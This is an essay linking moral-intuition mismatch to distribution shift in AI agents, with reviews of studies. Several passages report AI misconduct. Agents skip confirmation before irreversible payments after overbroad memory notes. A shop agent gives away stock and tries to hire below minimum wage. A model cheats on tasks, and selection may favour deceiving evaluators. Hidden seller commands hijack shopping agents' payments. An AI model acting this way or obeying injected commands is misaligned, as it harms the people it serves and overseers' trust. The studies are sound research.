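| Method | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushing him by hand | 31% |
| Pushing him with a pole | 33% |
| Opening a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| Opening a trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

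The killer's use of muscular force mattered, but touching the man or being close to him made hardly any difference. Few people would have guessed this by thinking about their own reactions, and few would defend it as a moral principle. The experiment therefore gives people a reason to trust those reactions less.

Greene is right that the facts matter to the argument, but the footbridge results discredit less of deontology than he would like. Deontologists also object to lying and breaking promises, as Berker points out, and muscular force has nothing to do with those objections. Even when the man would be dropped through a trapdoor instead of pushed, about four in ten people still thought it was wrong to kill him. Deontologists can also object that counting lives ignores something relevant, such as the difference between harming one person and failing to save another. Greene answers that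 consequentialists count lives deliberately and don't react to muscular force, but people who count lives deliberately can still leave out something important.

Facts about an intuition's origin or triggers are most useful when people already agree on what is morally relevant. Nearly everyone agrees that race should not affect a jury's verdict, and most would agree that using muscular force to cause a harm does not in itself make the harm worse. But people disagree about whether members of a community have special duties to each other, so an evolutionary account of loyalty will not settle how much they owe to strangers abroad. Greene later made a similarly modest claim about the role of science, saying that it can reveal hidden tensions among moral views people already hold.

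### Hayek and Singer

Friedrich Hayek used an argument of the same form in 1979 for a very different purpose. He thought that the conduct needed to preserve a small band of hunter-gatherers differed greatly from that needed in an open society based on exchange. In his view, large societies depend on market prices to coordinate the work of strangers, and on moral beliefs that evolved culturally to support markets. He worried that more and more people were growing up as members of large organisations without learning those beliefs, and that their old instincts were returning as a result. He called the demand for a just distribution "strictly an atavism, based on primordial emotions", meaning a survival from an earlier stage of human life.

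| | Hayek | Singer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling to distrust | The wish to share according to what people deserve | Indifference to distant strangers |
| Why it suited a small band | Members depended on sharing with one another | They could rarely help anyone far away |
| What has changed | Prices coordinate millions of strangers | Money can help people in almost any country |
| Further moral premise | A market order matters more than the sharing it rules out | Distance does not weaken a person's claim to help |

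The two feelings could be parts of a single rule that people should share with needy members of their own band and owe little to anyone else. Hayek would have people drop the sharing, and Singer would have them drop the restriction to their own band. Knowing that the rule came from small bands is not enough to decide which part to drop.

Hayek and Singer also each need factual premises. Hayek has to show that redistribution seriously endangers markets, but Denmark has both a generous welfare state and a market economy. Markets are also linked to fairer offers in anonymous games, which counts against treating a sense of fairness as a mere leftover from earlier social environments. Singer has to show that aid does enough good to justify what donors give up, and whether it does will vary by charity.

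### The dispute over moral enhancement

Moral enhancement is the proposal to improve people's moral psychology, with drugs or other biomedical means if necessary. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend it because they think humans may be "unfit for the future". They argue that human morality evolved to serve small groups competing for resources and doesn't equip people to deal with climate change, global inequality or the spread of dangerous weapons.

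Critics answer that mismatch plays at best a rhetorical role in this case. One does not need a theory of the Stone Age to see that governments are failing to deal with climate change. Persson and Savulescu choose which human tendencies to call defects by looking at present dangers, as Hayek did by looking at threats to markets. The evolutionary story then makes these tendencies seem deeply rooted and hard to change, even though evolved tendencies can respond quickly to circumstances and cultural ones can last for centuries.

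Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, two philosophers who oppose Persson and Savulescu's pessimism, accept that such tendencies are flexible. They compare hostility to outsiders to the water flea's armour, with scarcity or infectious disease as the trigger. On this view, inclusive societies depend on safety and prosperity. The critics think even this claims too much. Cross-cultural research has cast doubt on the supposed triggers, and some studies find no correlation between cooperation with one's own group and hostility to others.

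The critics also complain that the debate neglects human tolerance and interest in strangers. Humans are less aggressive towards each other than many other apes are, and may owe this to a long history of banding together against violent males or of sharing infant care. Where harvests vary from place to place, people have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their neighbours, so scarcity may have encouraged mutual aid as well as war. Archaeologists have found little evidence of widespread warfare before farming.

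These hypotheses are as uncertain as the ones they challenge, and the critics acknowledge that their own choice of evidence reflects their values. The critics are right that mismatch can't identify which human tendencies are defects. If kindness to strangers and hostility to strangers are both ancient, their age is no reason to prefer either. But not every use of mismatch is "rhetorical", because knowing why people feel revulsion at a harmless relationship, or which cue makes them ignore a distant child, can change what it is reasonable to believe.

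### What makes an act right and how to choose one

A standard of rightness states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. The two can differ. A surgeon's standard may be the patient's health, but she will probably meet it better by following a checklist than by thinking about health in general before every cut. Similarly, a consequentialist can advise people to keep their promises without calculating the results, if people who calculate tend to do more harm. Greene says he does not object to consequentialists such as the philosopher R. M. Hare, who used this kind of reasoning to justify rules that look deontological.

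Mismatch is mainly evidence about decision procedures, because any claim that a mismatched heuristic causes harm already assumes a moral standard. So Singer's principle could be the right standard even if people would do more good by following a simpler rule than by trying to apply the principle to every purchase.

Gigerenzer gives two reasons to doubt that people should try to calculate the best act. First, calculation requires a list of all the options, their possible consequences and the probabilities, which people have in a game of dice but rarely in life. Second, getting as close as possible to a full calculation doesn't always help. He bases this on the theory of the second best, a result in economics that shows that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

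Incomplete information can mislead people in a similar way. Suppose a donor has to choose between two projects, the first with an immediate benefit of 8 units and the second with 9. The first also has a later benefit of 3, which she could discover with some effort, and a later harm of 4, which nobody can measure. Its true value is 7, so the second project is better. She chooses correctly if she looks only at immediate benefits, but if she does the extra research, she values the first project at 11 and chooses wrongly.

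### Three policies for a changed setting

A woman who has always helped only people in her street learns that she can now send money to any country. She could keep her rule, consider each appeal on its merits, or adopt a new rule, such as giving 5% of her income every year to charities that an independent evaluator recommends.

| Policy | Works best when | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | Its cue is still reliable | Missing people whom the cue no longer picks out |
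| Reason case by case | The facts are available and there is time to weigh them | Leaving something out, often to one's own advantage |
| Adopt a new rule | Future cases resemble those it was made for | Trusting a new cue that is also unreliable |

If she keeps her old rule, she will still do some good and can see whether her help works. But she will spend £50 on a neighbour's minor inconvenience and nothing on saving a stranger's life, and she will never find out what she missed.

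Reasoning about each case lets her notice this, but she may reason badly. Gigerenzer retells a story about the economist Gary Becker, who was late for an oral examination and had to decide whether to park illegally. Becker weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a car park, and decided to take the risk. As he told it, he didn't consider anyone he might inconvenience. Similarly, a donor who considers every appeal separately can find something wrong with each one and give nothing.

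The new rule protects her from such excuses and saves her from studying hundreds of appeals. But the evaluator may favour results that are easy to count, such as vaccinations, over equally valuable work that is hard to measure, such as legal reform. She may also come to feel that her 5% has met all her obligations, and walk past a neighbour who has fallen on the ice.

She can avoid some of these errors by reasoning out a rule and following it until she has good reason to reconsider. She might review her rule for donations once a year. Her old rule still works for the neighbour on the ice, who needs help at once.

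## Distribution shift as the same problem in AI agents

Companies now use AI agents, programs that take actions on someone's behalf, for work that calls for social judgment, such as deciding which customers deserve a refund. Developers train an agent on one set of situations, and the agent then faces others. Machine-learning researchers call this difference distribution shift. The idea is close to ecological rationality, which Mirta Galesic proposed at a workshop as a better model of intelligence, according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021).

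### Loss in training and in use

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives a response to every situation. Developers choose a policy with a low average loss on the training situations, P. Its users care about its average loss on the situations they bring to it, Q:

L(π, P) = E[ℓ(π(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

L(π, Q) = E[ℓ(π(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from Q

For an agent that handles refunds, the symbols have these meanings:

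| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | What the agent can see of a request, such as the message and past orders |
| y | The response that the shop's norms call for |
| π(x) | The response that the policy gives |
| ℓ | The harm that results when the two responses differ |
| E | The average over all the requests in P or Q |

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to set an upper bound on the loss in deployment by adding a measure of the shift to the training loss. In a simple version, losses range from 0 to 1, a policy's training loss is 0.02, and a tenth of the situations in deployment are new while the rest resemble training. The loss in deployment is then at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, however badly the policy handles the new situations. If every situation might be new, the bound rises to 1, the maximum loss, even when the training loss is low.

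### Three ways a social setting can change

| What changes | In symbols | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situations occur in new proportions | The mix of x | Moving to a place where few newcomers return |
| The same act falls under a different norm | The right y for a given x | Smoking at a dinner where it now counts as a wrong |
| Other people react to the policy | Q depends on π | Sellers buying reviews because buyers trust them |

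Changes in the proportions of different cases have the most predictable effects. Suppose the refund agent's average loss is 0.01 on routine requests and 0.4 on disputes. If disputes rise from 2% of requests to 30%, its overall loss rises from about 0.018 to 0.127, and developers who know both averages can calculate this increase beforehand. The broader statistical term covariate shift covers any change in x that leaves the right responses unchanged. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

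A change in norms is a form of concept shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) says can occur where categories depend on a frame of reference. A gift to a client's purchasing manager may be a courtesy in one company and a bribe in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind because the change is external to the learning process. Someone has to inform the system, for example by giving it new, correctly labeled examples.

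*Performative Prediction* (2020) discusses people's reactions to predictions, noting that traffic forecasts affect traffic and recommendations shape what people like. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) describes how borrowers may change their profiles to suit a bank's lending model.

### When word of a generous policy spreads

Suppose an online shop's agent grants an exception, such as a late refund, to everyone who asks. The shop gains 4 from an honest request, because the customer stays loyal, and loses 6 from an exploitative one. If a proportion h of requests are honest, the average gain is

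4h − 6(1 − h) = 10h − 6,

so the policy breaks even when 60% are honest. At first 95% are honest and the shop gains 3.5 per request. Then word spreads until only 40% are honest, and the shop loses 2.0 per request.

The honest customers need not have changed. If they still send 95 requests a week, exploitative requests have risen from 5 a week to more than 140, and a weekly gain of 350 has become a loss of about 475. Testing the agent on old requests would not have revealed the danger, because customers wrote them before the policy existed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines performative risk as a policy's average loss on the situations that the policy itself brings about. Here, those situations are the requests that arrive after word has spread.

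*Performative Prediction* notes that the usual response to such changes is to retrain often on new data. In this example, retraining could make the agent alternate between refusing every request and granting every request. When 40% of requests are honest, the best policy is to refuse them all. The exploiters then give up, the honest share returns to 95%, and the next round of training favours granting everything again.

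A policy that accounts for the reaction can do better. Suppose the honest share falls in a straight line from 95% when the agent grants no requests to 40% when it grants all of them. Granting a random third of requests would then gain about 0.56 per request, although it would mean refusing many honest customers.

An agent can also change its own situation when nobody else is involved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a simulated world where an agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. Chopping faster always earned more points until the trees ran out. As the agent became more skilful, it usually felled them all, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

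### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Some systems fail in a new setting by no longer doing anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, a system instead keeps its skill but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Pursues" describes the system's behaviour, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the system to have desires.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. One agent was trained on a video game that rewarded it for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but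 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, much as someone who has lived through a shortage may keep hoarding food.

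Shah and colleagues found a more social example. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it was often accompanied by a bot that knew the order, so it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though its observations included the penalties. Copying one's peers is one of the social heuristics Gigerenzer describes, and it works only while the peers are competent.

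These experiments show that the failure is possible but not how common it is, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this.

### What later research has added

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when standard training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can still pass if that goal conflicts with the intended one in no more than 1% of training situations. They proposed having an adversary search for the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, then training the agent on those. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. Existing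 versions made it less common in their experiments but did not eliminate it.

This remedy assumes that developers can create the revealing situations and correctly score the agent's behavior in them. That is easy with a coin in a maze, but much harder when the agent will join a community whose norms the developers don't know.

Goals from early training can also outlast later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes, using more than 100 training sequences. They rewarded the agents for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and in some sequences then switched the reward to a different object. Agents still favoured features of the first object after the second stage, even when that stage no longer rewarded those features. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did. But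 when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it usually chose the gem. It therefore seems hard to predict which cue an agent will learn.

Researchers have found similar errors in the large language models behind current chatbots and agents. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that when a user asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. In both cases, something about the wording seems to have triggered a response suited to a different kind of message. Murray and colleagues used a program that searches for such failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them,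 but the failures usually recurred when the wording changed slightly.

Agents can also carry a rule from one task to another without any new training. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. The agents wrote notes to themselves, which the researchers loaded into later sessions involving high-stakes tasks such as large payments. Without the notes, two Claude models skipped a necessary check before an irreversible action less than 1% of the time. With the notes, they skipped it 35 to 81% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task.

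The agents acted unsafely partly because their notes left out the limits of the permission. Suppose an agent records "act without asking" but omits "when deleting old files". If 30% of its later work is of other kinds and needs a check, following the note exactly will make it act wrongly 30% of the time, although the note still applies to old files. Overbroad notes can't be the whole explanation, because the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases when they received the full record of the earlier conversation instead. All the payments and other dangers were simulated.

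### How far the comparison with people holds

Aquatic insects did well by flying towards polarised light as long as only water gave it off, and the video-game agent did well by going right as long as the coin was there. Success in the first setting could not show which feature either rule relied on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" when it concerns an agent's goals. Researchers resolved the ambiguity in much the same way in both cases, by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. The evidence about AI agents is better than most evidence about people in one respect, because researchers can run an identical policy in the old setting and the new one.

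Investigators of AI agents also have to check whether the rule was bad from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it goal misspecification when the goal that developers or users give a model is an imperfect substitute for what they want. This can be hard to tell apart from goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training and so learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one.

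The comparison with evolution is looser. Langosco and colleagues note that people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, although evolution favoured those desires because they helped people reproduce. But *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, while training adjusts the AI system itself. Training is in some ways more like the learning and cultural transmission that also shape human rules.

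Researchers can sometimes inspect an AI system's whole training history, but nobody can recover the full record of ancestral social life. Murray and colleagues traced several failures of an open model, Tülu 3, to patterns in its training data, which its developers had published. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its data private.

Developers can also retrain an agent or tell it the local rule. People can be told rules too, but nobody can change their habits overnight. Telling an agent the rule seems to help. *NormGym* (2026) finds that strong models largely follow norms once someone states them, though they struggle to infer them from other people's behaviour. Retraining does not always work. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on invented documents meant to keep it from misbehaving more widely after it learned to cheat on tasks. Tests suggested that the model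 had absorbed the intended belief, but learning to cheat still led to wider misbehaviour.

Copies of the same agent also share its flaws, so they tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers each have an independent 2% chance of falling for a new trick. About 20 will lose money. If 1,000 shops instead use the same agent, and there is a 2% chance that its policy is vulnerable to the trick, then probably none will lose money, but if the policy is vulnerable, all of them may. The average is still 20, but a cheat who finds the flaw can exploit it everywhere. A single update could also fix it everywhere, whereas each gullible shopkeeper has to learn separately.

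An AI agent also has no evolutionary fitness of the kind that biologists use to judge whether a trait does harm. Some researchers do apply selection to AI, however. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that natural selection would act on AI populations, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which ones receive resources. In that model, if deceiving human evaluators wins a system more resources, selection favours deception as well as ability. Success at being copied is therefore a poor standard for an agent's conduct, just as reproductive success was a poor guide to whether the childless woman at the roadside was living well.

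The standard has to come from people's aims or from ethics. Developers can write some of it down, but they can't foresee every setting. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to find the best action even in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate". People may disagree about what is best in those situations. For example, a refund agent that rejects two thirds of requests at random may satisfy the shop's owner but treat most of the shop's honest customers unfairly.

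## How AI agents fare in unfamiliar communities and markets

An agent that joins a new community often has to learn some of its norms after arriving. Researchers use the term normative competence for the ability to infer a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions and to adjust to them. A new care home worker needs this ability to learn when someone may change the television channel, or how residents line up for snacks.

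An agent that fails in a new community may be following a rule from its training that doesn't fit there, which is the closest parallel to mismatch in people. But it may also be unable to work out the local norm, or it may never have received the information it needed. A different result would point to each cause:

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A rule carried over from training | The agent does well in a similar community where that rule happens to be correct |
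| Missing ability | A person or a stronger model succeeds with the same information |
| Missing information | The agent succeeds once it can see the missing facts |

### Learning a hidden norm

*NormGym* places a newcomer in a simulated café with several other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door. The café has a hidden norm, and when an agent breaks it, a red cross marks the offender for everyone to see. A newcomer that breaks the norm once loses as many points as it can earn by reaching both goals.

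The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms, so that models couldn't rely on customs they had met in training:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue bends one step to the right, then runs straight |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

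The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down what it thinks the norm is and revising this as it goes. The researchers then freeze its stated belief and run six tests, three in the café and three in a new place such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm can't pass by luck. To pass, the agent must reach both goals without breaking the norm.

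| | Passed in the café | Passed in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The three large models reached most of their goals, so the errands themselves were not the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so it could follow most of the norms but often failed to work them out. This comparison alone can't show whether it lacked the ability or the information to work them out, because stating the norm makes up for both. But people used the same interface, and at least one person did well on most norms, so the evidence a newcomer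 needed was usually available.

The human score counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. An ordinary person might therefore do no better than Claude Opus 5. The researchers included people mainly to check that the norms could be learned.

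### Having to offend in order to learn

The models' stated beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol said it believed that agents must not move close to members of another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but the model revised its belief only after it was sanctioned itself. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

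An agent that learns only from the sanctions it receives has to offend before it can improve. Suppose a building has ten doors and people may leave by only one. A newcomer who watches a few others leave can choose correctly the first time, while one who tries doors at random and learns only from being rebuked will use 4.5 wrong doors on average. Using a wrong door does little harm, but a care robot's first mistake might injure a resident, and the foragers killed strangers for omitting a ritual, so those strangers had no chance to learn from the mistake.

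The experiment's design may have added to this weakness. Other agents' sanctions appeared as red crosses in a picture, while the written prompt also told the model when it had received one itself. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, plus a few older steps that had led to sanctions. Researchers could test this explanation by describing everyone's sanctions in the same words and keeping them in memory for the same number of steps. If the models then learned from other agents' mistakes, missing information would explain part of the failure.

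People in real communities often sanction someone without saying what the offence was. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied a newcomer that could get help with difficult questions only by following a group's hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others replied "No response." and withheld their reasoning. A newcomer with only a record of the last ten debates hardly ever learned the norm, even when a much stronger model wrote its messages. A component that looked for norms and edited the newcomer's messages helped, but the benefit varied greatly with the norm and the model.

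The newcomers also copied habits that had nothing to do with the norm. In one case the group required only a particular symbol, but members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's description of the norm included all four and invented a purpose for each. Copying everything is a sensible first step when silence is the only penalty, because the newcomer can't tell from silence which habit matters. But the copying continued when Wynn and colleagues explicitly penalised unnecessary behaviour. Children copy unnecessary actions too, though less often when they have another explanation for the actions or when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

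*NormGym* included a similar test with a better result. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of the eight norms. It may have done better because the sanction, a red cross, appears at the moment of the offence, or because the test used only norms it had already mastered. Running the same model with both kinds of sanction would show how much the sanction's clarity matters.

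### A shop run by a helpful assistant

Tests with arbitrary norms can show whether an agent is able to learn, but they show little about the habits it already has. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows more about those habits. The company and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. A blog post about the experiment by the programmer Simon Willison, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions. They included the task of making profits, so ignorance of the goal can't explain why the agent made none in the first phase.

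Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for other metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If an item costs $8 and normally sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent praised the point and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

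Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Agreeing quickly and taking people at their word is useful when someone wants help with an essay, but a shopkeeper who does the same will lose money to customers who enjoy haggling, as many of Claude's customers did.

But helpfulness doesn't explain all the losses. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit, so a lack of ability is a better explanation here. A lack of information may explain some of the sales below cost.

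For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

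Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with either one the shop gave up all the revenue from the sale. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

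The improved agent still had trouble with unusual requests. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone mentioned that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. It also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The onion mistake seems to have come from missing information or a failure to check, since the agent dropped the plan as soon as it learned of the law.

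The sales figures can't show which change mattered most, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together while customers gradually tired of asking for discounts. A better test of whether helpfulness caused the bad pricing would keep the model and tools the same and vary only how a request arrives. If the agent sets profitable prices from a spreadsheet but abandons them when a customer pleads, the likely cause is a habit of agreeing. Bad prices in both cases would probably mean that it lacks the skill to run a shop.

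### Buying from whoever answers first

Agents could also represent customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. In its larger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each shopping agent had to find the business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. A purchase that met only some of the requirements had no value.

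GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible total benefit for customers when they were given the three businesses that best matched each customer's request. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, so some of the lost benefit was due to poor information about which businesses were suitable.

More information could also lead to worse outcomes. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

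Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose the first of three proposals 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from serving better food.

Taking the first acceptable offer is a form of satisficing, and it can be a good rule for a person who has to telephone each restaurant. It works badly when waiting does no harm and offers differ. Suppose a customer values a meal at $20 and three suitable restaurants offer it for $12, $10 and $8, in random order. An agent that takes the first offer gains $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and picks the cheapest gains $12.

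We can't tell whether the agents learned to favor the first offer in training or can't consider several offers at once. In another experiment, when three identical businesses appeared together in search results, the strongest models chose each about equally often. Their preference for the first offer therefore seems to depend on offers arriving one at a time. A market could hold back all proposals until several had arrived, much as Airbnb holds back reviews. If agents then chose the best offer, they must have been able to compare offers all along.

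Some sellers in the experiments claimed false awards, invented customer reviews, or hid commands to the shopping agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. Resistance varied so much between models that gullibility can't be an unavoidable result of training on human text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer describe the best agents.

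### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may cooperate well with familiar partners because it has adapted to their habits. Melting Pot, a set of tests from 2021, checked for this by placing reinforcement-learning agents among partners they hadn't met in training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that extended the idea to agents based on language models.

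Twenty-five teams submitted agents for situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. Teams could practise on public versions, but the final scenarios and many of the partners were new. In some tests, the agent joined a majority that behaved differently. In others, copies of the agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating when outsiders joined.

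The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required agents to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour.

Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. Their designs may have contained rules that suited only those scenarios, though the final scenarios may also have been harder. Organisers could separate these explanations by giving both sets to agents whose designers had seen neither. Limited ability probably also hurt the agents' performance, since every team had to use Gemma 2, a small model that sometimes produced irrelevant text. Smith and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which make the contest weak evidence about what current agents can do with strangers.

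### A social network without people

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found only about 120,000 agents that had posted anything.

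*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites two studies that found the agents' overall pattern of activity quite similar to that of people on human sites, with a few posts and users attracting most of the attention. But exchanges between agents were very different from those between people. More than nine in ten authors never returned to a discussion they had started, whereas people on Reddit take part in roughly 30 to 40% of their own. Interactions were mutual only 3.3% of the time, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. Of the 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 received a single downvote.

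Missing information and missing incentives are enough to explain much of the silence, so it doesn't show that agents can't reciprocate. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that a typical agent visited every 30 minutes to carry out a checklist from the site, and kept no memory between sessions. An agent that can't remember who helped it can't play tit-for-tat, whatever its other abilities. The agents on the site also had nothing to gain from a good reputation.

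Changes to the site's instructions support this explanation. Agents' behaviour changed at once when the site limited how often they could post. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. A more direct test would give memory to a random half of the agents, then give a random half of those with memory and a random half of those without it a reason to care about their standing. If agents with both still ignored those who had replied to them, a lack of social ability would be more plausible.

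### Whether rules, institutions or training would be enough

The simplest remedy is to tell agents the local norms, which worked well in *NormGym*. Employers already do this for new staff with a handbook, which an agent can read in seconds.

But a handbook covers only what its authors thought to include. Wynn and colleagues point out that norms cover almost every kind of behaviour, vary from group to group, and can shift within a single series of meetings. An agent can also keep a habit that conflicts with its stated goal, as the shop agent did when it gave away stock despite its instructions to make a profit.

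Institutions can help an agent when instructions fail to. The shop's procedure only required the agent to look up a price before quoting one, which it could do without becoming a tougher negotiator. Medieval judges helped traders in a similar way by telling them whom to avoid. The chief executive was less successful because it shared the agent's weaknesses, so checks on an agent should probably come from a person, a fixed rule or a different model. Even with such checks, a procedure written for pricing snacks would not help the agent with a contract for onions.

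A third possibility is to train agents in many different communities until they learn how to learn norms. *NormGym* tried a limited version of this, training a small open model on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. The model's accuracy at judging whether a move broke an unfamiliar norm rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But when it had to enter a café and discover the norm for itself, the best training method raised its success rate only from zero to 13.7%. The trained models still hardly revised their beliefs after watching others.

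Penalties alone can teach an agent to avoid breaking norms by standing still, which also keeps it from completing tasks such as fetching coffee. When much simpler agents were trained from scratch and punished for collisions and violations, they stood still for more than half their steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they never moved at all.

These results are evidence against the idea that a little practice on varied norms will be enough. They are weaker evidence about large models, which already did far better than small ones without special training. Training a large model in thousands of communities, with sanctions that are sometimes late, unclear or mistaken, would be a much stronger test.
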